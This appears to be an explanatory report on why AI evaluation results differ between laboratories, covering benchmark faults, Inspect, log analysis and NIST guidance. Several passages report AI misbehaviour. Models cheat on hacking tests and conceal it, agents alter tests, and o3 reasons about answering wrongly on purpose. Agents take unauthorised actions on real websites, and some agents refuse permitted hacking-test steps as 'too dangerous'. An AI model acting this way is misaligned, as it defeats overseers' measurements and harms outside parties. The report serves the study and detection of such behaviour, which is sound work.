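Even with a fixed budget, an agent's results vary between runs. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation and several other properties that an average score hides. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and deals with a simulated customer. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

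The study's twelve measures fall under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and spends similar amounts each time.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules of the task, and how badly.

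The researchers measure the consistency of results as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs gets 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the score measures consistency and not ability. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. With only five runs, luck can inflate the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 rather than 0, because it would sometimes get four or five matching results.

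Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

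These results come from one scaffold per benchmark, and the researchers' way of combining the measures is one of many possible. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that averaging does not hide rare but serious failures. For a regulator, running every task several times and publishing the results for each task is the simplest and most useful part of the method. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an optional setting.

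### Faults in the benchmarks

Some disagreements, and some false agreements, come from the tasks themselves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults. The first part covers the tasks, which an agent should be able to solve only if it has the ability being tested. This part includes checks that the test clears away data left by earlier runs and keeps the answers out of the agent's reach. The second covers the scoring, which should register a success only when the agent has done the task. The third covers reporting, including known weaknesses and statistical uncertainty.

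Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty scoring and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They measured the effect of several faults and used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | agents could alter the tests | 100% possible without solving any task |
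| τ-bench (airline tasks) | doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | scoring accepted attacks that had not worked | about 33 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | tests tried too few kinds of input | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | loose text matching and an unchecked grader model | 1.4–5.2% too high |
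| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | the live websites had changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

Most of these faults would distort two laboratories' results in the same way. The OSWorld fault would also make their results differ if they ran the test months apart, because 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working as websites changed. The checklist therefore advises developers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark.

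Faulty tasks can distort absolute scores more than rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. These defects would have affected a rule with a fixed pass mark more than a rule that compares a new model with a known one.

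### Agents that exploit or recognise the test

Agents find some of these faults before the evaluators do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to reach the flag in a hacking task by breaking the rules, such as by searching the internet for the solution or attacking systems outside the test. None was told to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often.

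These figures include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts had succeeded, an evaluator that accepted them would have reported a success rate 14 percentage points higher than one that marked them as failures. AISI reviews the runs behind its published results by hand and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated them. In contrast, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

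Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because models did not reliably disclose cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. Small details can reveal the test to the agent. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages showed the agent a folder name containing the word "benchmark". In 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an openly available agent, in an isolated test system, and despite precautions the agent worked out which organisation was running the system. Two laboratories whose simulations differ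 in realism may therefore get different behaviour from the same model. If both simulations are easy to recognise, their results may agree but still poorly predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Reading the logs

A log records an agent's instructions, commands, outputs and, where available, its written reasoning. It can show whether a failed run ended in a refusal, a broken tool or an exhausted budget, all of which score zero. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by staff of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, describes how to examine logs systematically. The evaluator decides what the analysis is for, organises the logs, reads a sample and narrows the question to something detectable. The evaluator then builds a scanner to search for it, checks the scanner against human judgements and analyses the results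 statistically.

In one worked example, researchers ran each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run, and the scores were unexpectedly low. In some of the low-scoring runs, the agent had declined to take key steps because they were "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then had a language model read each complete log and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. A second laboratory that ran the same tasks with the model's safeguards switched off would probably see fewer refusals and a higher score, and researchers could find the reason in the logs.

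The guide also lists signs that an agent took a shortcut, such as succeeding in suspiciously few steps or solving hard tasks while failing easy ones. The same approach can uncover faults that lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often, and then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Without them, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Nearly all of the rise came from removing tasks that agents almost never solved in all five attempts. An earlier audit had found 24 faulty tasks, so two independent groups nearly agreed about the errors in this benchmark.

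Logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the corrected tasks, but simulated customers got GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The scanner also makes errors. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes start doing the task instead of judging the log, or flag something that is not there. They advise evaluators to make the scanner quote the relevant passage, to check a sample of the logs it did not flag, and to retest it whenever they change its underlying model. Two laboratories that want to compare cheating rates therefore need to share the instructions and model for both the scanner and the agent. Some logs are also incomplete. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of that part of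 its study.

### Tests without the internet

In July 2026, agents in AISI's hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it. The agents took 19 such actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two tasks, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live access, and AISI has changed the security of its own tests.

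These restrictions make new scores harder to compare with old ones. An agent without internet access cannot download a tool or look up how a program works, so it may fail tasks that it could solve with access. It also cannot search for a published solution, so it may no longer pass tasks that it previously passed by copying one. A lower score could come from either effect. If a regulator is concerned about attackers, who have internet access, the new score may understate the risk.

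Evaluators can check logs from the earlier tests to see which successes depended on online material and whether that material was legitimate help or the answer itself. They can also run an older model under the new conditions and measure how much its score changes. That change is only a rough correction for newer models, which may use the internet better, and evaluators cannot measure it once the developer has withdrawn the older model. A saved copy of selected web pages would give every tester the same material and keep agents off real websites, but an agent may notice that the rest of the internet is missing.

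## Shared evaluation software: Inspect and its alternatives

Laboratories that write their own test software will differ in some of the ways they word prompts, extract answers and score them. Using the same software removes much of this variation. UK AISI built a shared package called Inspect and released it as open-source software in May 2024. It runs question-and-answer tests and agent tests on commercial models or models hosted by the tester.

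### How Inspect runs a test

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions with their correct answers, solvers that produce the model's reply to each question, and a scorer that marks the reply. The example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* tests whether a model can work out what people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The correct answer in the dataset is "pantry".

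This example uses three solvers. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the prompt to the model, and the third has the model criticise its reply and answer again. The model's final answer might be "She will look where she put it, in the pantry", which is correct but not identical to the stored answer. The scorer therefore uses a grader model to check whether the reply contains the right fact. Inspect then averages the marks across all questions and calculates a standard error.

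A laboratory that dropped the self-criticism step would still be using Inspect and the same questions, but its protocol would be different. To run the same test, two laboratories need to share both the harness and the task file, which names the dataset, solvers and scorer.

In an agent test, the solver is an agent scaffold, and Inspect runs the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's computer. AISI also publishes sandbox plug-ins because some existing sandboxes could run Python code safely but did not let the agent use the internet or the file system.

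### What the log contains

Inspect writes a log for every run. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields, which cover most of the settings that make scores differ:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | name, version, options, code repository and commit (the exact saved state of the code) |
| Questions | dataset location, number and ID of each question, whether the order was shuffled |
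| Models | name, temperature and other settings, any grader models |
| Limits | tokens, messages, time and cost allowed per question |
| Software | package versions, type of sandbox and its configuration |
| Each attempt | question, correct answer, full conversation, tool calls, errors, tokens used, score |
| Results | averages, number of attempts scored and not scored, how repeated attempts were combined |

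The full text of each question is more useful than its ID, because different questions can have the same ID, as happened with Entity-Matching in the HELM rerun. The log also records when a service passed a request to a different model, as some services do after a refusal.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the tester asks for more. For many providers, it also saves an identifier for each request, which the provider can use to look up the exchanges that Inspect didn't save.

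Testers can change a score after the run, for example to correct a grader's mistake. Inspect's log keeps both the original score and the new one, with the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. But the log is an ordinary file that a dishonest tester could rewrite, so it does not prove that the run took place. Proving that would require other methods, some of them cryptographic.

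### What a second party needs besides the log

A second party also needs the code for the task. The log identifies the commit and shows whether the tester had uncommitted changes, but it does not contain those changes. If there were any, the second party cannot be sure of running the same code. For agent tests, the second party also needs the files the tester used to build the sandbox.

Reproducing a result requires access to the same version of the model on the same terms, with safeguards on or off as they were in the original run. The log gives the model's name and can give the address of the service, but not the numerical precision the provider used or how busy its servers were.

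*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) gives examples in which changing only the date in a model's standing instructions changed which answer it chose. Inspect logs the date if the task supplies it, but not if the provider adds it after the request has left Inspect.

A regulator should be careful about resuming a run from a developer's log. Inspect can resume an interrupted run from its log, but this executes code named in the log, and the UK AI Security Institute advises doing it only with trusted logs. The regulator could resume the run on an isolated machine or start a new run with code it has inspected.

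### Who uses Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) confirms that the American institute also runs its evaluations on Inspect. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, the code has more than 240 contributors, and other governments use it, though the announcement does not name them.

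Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Converting its tests for partners who used other software had been "quite painful", according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo expected the move to take weeks and introduce new bugs, and it gave up some control over the design. In return, it could share tests more easily and get features that would have taken it months to build.

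There is less evidence about whether developers use Inspect. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists frontier laboratories among Inspect's contributors, but a company can contribute code without using Inspect for the scores in its model reports.

Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. AISI launched it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute. By May 2026 it held more than 120 evaluations, with over 200 tasks between them. It includes GPQA, Cybench and many other benchmarks whose results developers publish.

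A laboratory needs more than a harness to test advanced models. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its technical set-up. The Playbook's five parts cover running evaluations, isolating them, managing access to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting the largest open models. A new institute could copy the whole system or only the parts it lacks.

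### Other shared tools

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness as a tool for reproducing published results. The harness's early scoring rule gave LLaMA-65B its low MMLU score. Stanford's HELM is both a program and a published set of results. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), it began with 30 models and 42 scenarios and measured seven properties, including accuracy, robustness and fairness. Singapore's Moonshot, from the government-backed AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted replies.

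| | Inspect | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | UK AISI | EleutherAI | Stanford University | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore |
| Main purpose | building and running new tests, including agent tests | rerunning standard benchmarks | comparing many models under one protocol | testing models and the applications built on them |
| Design | interchangeable solvers, tools and scorers | one definition file per benchmark | fixed scenarios and measures | ready-made sets of tests plus red-teaming |
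| Main output | detailed log of every attempt | benchmark scores | public tables of results | test report |

HELM's scores are the easiest to compare because one team runs every model in much the same way. Inspect is more flexible, so its users have to agree on more settings before they can compare their results. A government testing for a new danger will usually need this flexibility, since a fixed set of older benchmarks will not cover that danger.

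Harbor is a newer program for testing agents. Normally, developers have to connect each agent to each benchmark separately. With Harbor, they write one adapter for each benchmark and one connection for each agent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harbor supports 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks separately would take 1,760 pieces of software, compared with 102 using Harbor. Inspect can run Harbor's tests through an add-on.

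### Keeping shared tests correct

Benchmark code stops working if nobody maintains it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 27 collections of code for safety benchmarks. Of these, 21 relied on an OpenAI software library, and six of those had problems because the library had changed. When two evaluators repaired the code independently, one rewrote the calls to the library and the other changed the library itself. Both versions ran, but anyone comparing their scores would not have known that the code was different. If evaluators use a shared collection, one person can make the repair for everybody.

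Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe how they maintained Inspect Evals, when it had about 70 evaluations, in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Volunteers converted published benchmarks in five-week projects and checked each other's work. Reviewers read logs to check that a good model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model fail. They then ran leading models on part of each benchmark and investigated any result that differed from the original by more than 5%.

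Such gaps were fairly common, often because the original researchers had not published settings like the temperature. Some of the original code also had bugs, so a match with the published score did not guarantee that a test was correct.

To save money, volunteers often checked only 10–20% of a benchmark, or as much as $100 would buy. If a model always solves the same half of a 1,000-question benchmark, its scores on random 10% samples have a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points. A perfect conversion would then fall outside a 5-point margin about a quarter of the time, while one with a real 4-point error would often pass. This check can catch large errors, such as the 15-point gap in the LLaMA-65B scores, but not small ones.

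Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing models question by question, which an Inspect log makes possible. Suppose model A answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 54%. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 points plus or minus 9.7, so B could be the better model. If the logs show that A alone was right on 16 questions and B alone on 4, comparing question by question narrows the interval to 6 points plus or minus 4.3, which favours A. Two laboratories that test the same model can compare their results in the same way.

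Every task in Inspect Evals has a version such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently. In February 2026, for example, MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, went from 3-A to 4-B after the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per task and added new options. A newer model might score higher under 4-B only because it had more time. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises users to rerun the older model on the new version or test the newer model on the old one.

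The task version does not cover Inspect itself, which also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several fixed bugs that could have changed scores:

- Two scoring functions gave full marks when the clean-up of the correct answer left nothing to compare.
- A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options.
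- When a tester ran several models at once through Hugging Face's software, Inspect could use the first model and its settings for all of them.

*inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) accepts any release of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards. Two laboratories could therefore run the same version of a task, one with the fix for blank options that came in release 0.3.287 and the other without it. To rule out such differences, they have to compare the package versions in their logs.

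On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests because its maintainers could not keep checking everything themselves. Contributors now keep their code elsewhere and submit a register entry, which Inspect Evals links to a fixed commit. This prevents an update to one test from breaking another, but Inspect Evals' *About the Register* acknowledges that most quality checks no longer block a listing. A regulator should not treat a listing as a sign that anyone has confirmed a test's results.

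### What common software leaves open

Two laboratories that run the same task file with the same release of Inspect will use the same prompt templates and scoring code and produce logs in the same format. They can still get different results because of how a provider runs the model, as happened in the HELM rerun.

Evaluators who share software must still decide how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities. Abbas and colleagues ran models without special prompts or scaffolds to treat every model alike. That suits a general comparison, but it can understate what a determined attacker could achieve. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Inspect can run outside agents as well as its own, so two laboratories could both use it and still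 get scores this far apart.

The scaffold usually affects scores less than the model does. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks. After they allowed for differences between benchmarks, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was about five times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that one model is stronger than another when it scores far higher, but a model just below a threshold might cross it with a better scaffold.

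A harness also doesn't show which test is relevant. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly because of their choice of benchmarks.

### The case against relying on one tool

If every laboratory uses the same faulty code, their results will agree but be wrong. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that a central collection could spread its errors across the field.

A scoring error has already affected results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking led by Princeton researchers that uses a shared harness to avoid common bugs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compared two of HAL's scaffolds on τ-bench's airline tasks. The general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than the one designed for the benchmark. The benchmark scored an attempt only if the agent formally ended the conversation, and the general-purpose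 agent often stopped without doing so. Only 51% of its attempts were therefore scored, and HAL recorded the rest as failures.

When Liu applied the same scoring rule to the missing attempts, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the airline's database unchanged. On tasks that required changing it, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. Still, anyone who reran HAL's code would have reproduced the error and might have taken the matching score as confirmation.

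HAL's reported costs were also exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs, because the software counted some model calls twice.

Supporters of shared tools can point out that Liu found these faults without running any agents because HAL had published its code and logs. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors he reported. A laboratory's private harness might contain similar mistakes that no outsider could find. But as of early November the maintainers had added warnings without correcting the archived scores, and the discovery had depended on one volunteer.

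It is hard to tell how common such errors are, because users notice a crash more easily than a plausible wrong score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 problems that users had reported in 57 harnesses. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of them, though the true share is probably higher. Missing features, poor documentation and unchecked inputs were all reported more often. Only 22.8% of the harnesses calculated the uncertainty in their scores.

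Running a second, independently written program protects against software faults better than running the first program twice. Harbor's developers test their adapters by running the same agent and model on the original benchmark and on their own version. Even so, on all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached human review, their adapter never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so no agent could pass.

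Independent scoring of saved logs is cheaper because nobody has to run the model again, but it can produce wrong scores. Liu rescored old logs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with that benchmark's newer software. The software did not recognise how four of the files had been recorded, so it rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. Those files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished normally. Scoring a few logs with known results first would have revealed the fault.

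The other objection is that one government has too much influence over Inspect. AISI hosts the code, and a change it makes for its own needs could alter test results in another country. However, AISI does not have sole control. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) credits Inspect jointly to AISI and Meridian Labs, where its creator, JJ Allaire, now works. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains Inspect Evals. Inspect also has an MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, which lets anyone copy and change the code.

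A separate copy would need constant work. In October 2026 alone, Inspect's developers added support for GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a copy frozen in September might not have run these models properly. If several countries kept their own copies, differences between harnesses would also return. A regulator could instead require a particular release of Inspect for official tests. Before moving to a newer release, it could run the same models on both to see whether their scores change.

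## Written procedures from NIST and the Network

Two laboratories that run the same release of Inspect still have to choose a benchmark, word the prompts, decide how many attempts to allow and work out how uncertain the result is. In January 2026 NIST published draft advice on these choices, NIST AI 800-2, and in July the Network published guidance that builds on it. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics, and none of the three documents is binding.

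### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program or a grader model does the scoring. It applies to agents as well as language models and is intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI drew on its work testing frontier models with American AI companies and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

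| Part of the draft | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | state what the evaluation is for; choose benchmarks that fit; consider whether models have trained on the questions |
| Running the evaluation | design the protocol; write the code; track results; look for bugs |
| Analysis and reporting | calculate the uncertainty; share settings and results for each question; claim only what the results support |

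The objective affects every later step of an evaluation. A company buying a customer-service chatbot may care about average performance, while NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments may look at a model's best or worst behaviour. The protocol should allow comparison between models, resemble real use, stay affordable and, where the objective calls for it, bring out the model's best performance. An evaluator can rarely do all four equally well.

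In the part on analysis, NIST names the randomness of the model's outputs and the choice of test questions as two sources of statistical variation. It adds that a calculation may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment. Two laboratories that word their prompts differently could therefore report scores of 60% and 68%, each plus or minus 2 points, and both error bars could be correct even though they do not overlap.

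NIST took comments on its January draft until 31 March 2026. The Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. A regulator that cited the draft in a rule would be citing a text that may change.

### Comments on the draft

The researchers from Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. They want evaluators to include the robustness and confidence tests from their own study of agents, as well as repeated runs. They also warn that marking errors distort measures of confidence more than measures of accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly solves a task with high confidence will look overconfident. When the researchers left out τ-bench tasks with known marking errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

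They recommend that evaluators limit their claims according to how people will use the agent. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The case for measuring reliability is weaker in tests of misuse. An attacker who can try a hundred times does not need a reliable agent, so a low reliability score would not reassure a regulator much. Running every task five times in each of three wordings also costs about fifteen times as much as running it once.

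The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, applied the draft to the question of whether language models show racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, argues that the most important decisions come when evaluators define what to measure, because even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination that nobody looked for.

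The signatories want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and health care to test for disparate treatment, where identical inputs produce different outputs for people in different protected groups, and for disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups. They also ask for stricter standards and specially designed benchmarks for these fields, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test uncovers harm. In several places they ask NIST to "require" a practice, which it cannot do in voluntary guidance.

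NFHA found two problems that affect whether a test can be repeated. People checking the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also realised that the provider of its grader model could withdraw the model, which would break the evaluation. A laboratory can prepare by scoring the same saved answers with a second grader while the first is still available, to learn how much the scores would shift.

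The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that certifiers, insurers and people checking legal compliance increasingly rely on evaluation results. It asks NIST to consider these readers, many of whom have no technical background.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been included. The same average can estimate both, but each needs different error bars.

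Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, the evaluator runs each one *k* times, and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is *p*, which varies from question to question. The standard errors are:

- for benchmark accuracy, the square root of [average of *p*(1 − *p*)] / (*n* × *k*)
- for generalized accuracy, the square root of [variance of *p* + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *k*] / *n*

The variance of *p* appears only in the formula for generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. In an invented benchmark of 200 questions, a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half and a 30% chance in the other, so its average is 60%. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.15 and the variance of *p* is 0.09.

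| Runs per question | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

With more runs, the evaluator can measure the model's accuracy on these 200 questions almost exactly. But more runs cannot reduce the error for generalized accuracy below 2.1 points, because they add no new questions.

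Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points here for a single run. NIST's *New Report* explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the error bars for benchmark accuracy too wide.

The distinction affects how to interpret a gap between two laboratories' scores. Suppose each runs 200 questions like these ten times on the same model, and their scores are 5 points apart. If they used the same questions, chance would produce a gap of more than 2.4 points only about one time in twenty, so their set-ups probably differ. If each wrote its own 200 questions of the same kind, chance would produce a gap of more than 6.4 points about as often, so a 5-point gap is only weak evidence that their set-ups differ.

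The larger figure assumes that both sets are random draws from one pool. But benchmark writers often choose questions that current models get wrong or that are easy to mark. This makes it hard to say what wider set the questions represent, so an error bar for generalized accuracy may look more exact than it is.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical tool that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a* and each question has a difficulty *d*. The probability *p* of a correct answer then follows from

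log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The left-hand side, the logit, turns a probability into a number that can take any value. Each AI model's ability is a fixed number, while the questions' difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. This distribution represents the wider set of questions. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random terms. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) uses the same scale of ability and difficulty, which comes from the theory of examinations, and treats language models as the test takers.

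An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty and a 27% chance for one with a difficulty of 2. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model's generalized accuracy is about 65%. This is lower than 73% because hard questions reduce its accuracy more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 AI models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave scores similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower error bars for generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, a regulator could say that one model did better on the test, but not that it is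 better at graduate-level science.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task, while repeated runs would be relatively more useful for the logic task.

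Estimates of difficulty can also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or some of the labels are wrong.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as normally distributed difficulties, although the method gives evaluators some ways to check them. The choice of analysis can also change how strong the evidence looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. A simple paired comparison of factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer gave a p-value of 0.046 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one), while a mixed model gave a p-value below 0.001. A regulator that required a p-value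 below 0.01 would accept the mixed model's result but not the paired comparison's, so it should name the method before anyone runs the test.

### The Network's guidance step by step

The Network's members reached a preliminary consensus after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They completed the guidance around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run tests that others wrote.

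The evaluator begins by writing down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. For example, "finding known flaws in web servers" is specific enough to test and makes clear that the test does not cover phishing, while "hacking ability" is too vague. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure each one separately.

Next, the evaluator surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of their questions. If the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, or all score near zero, the evaluator can't use it to distinguish between them. The evaluator also records whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or is only related to it. If it is only related, the evaluator needs further evidence of the connection. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever is easy to score by machine, so they should decide deliberately whether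 to automate.

The evaluator then designs the protocol. The Network leaves the temperature, provider and number of attempts to evaluators, asking them to choose settings that suit their objective and to write them down. Two laboratories can follow the guidance and get different scores, but a third party with their records should be able to work out why.

If the evaluator wants to improve the prompts or settings, it first divides the test items into three sets that do not overlap:

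- **Exploratory set:** a few items, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score only

The evaluator should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The Network calls using the same items for tuning and for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on those tasks and reports the best score, that score will average about 63%. With the same prompt, the model would average about 50% on new tasks.

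When a benchmark is small, keeping the sets apart leaves few tasks for evaluation. With 40 tasks, the evaluation set would have only 8 to 12. A single run of ten tasks can have a standard error of about 16 points, which is too large to settle most disputes between laboratories. The Network says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its percentage of the benchmark, so an evaluator with thousands of items can keep most of them for the final score.

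When writing the code, evaluators should number each version so that they can trace a score to the code that produced it. They should also keep the parts of the program separate and describe any known limitations. They then alternate small and larger trial runs, and start the full run only once everything works.

The guidance asks evaluators to keep a long list of records:

- the purpose of the test, what it measures and how they divided the items
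- the model version, the provider and any known details of how it serves the model
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the exact version of the code, the prompts, the sampling settings and the reasoning effort
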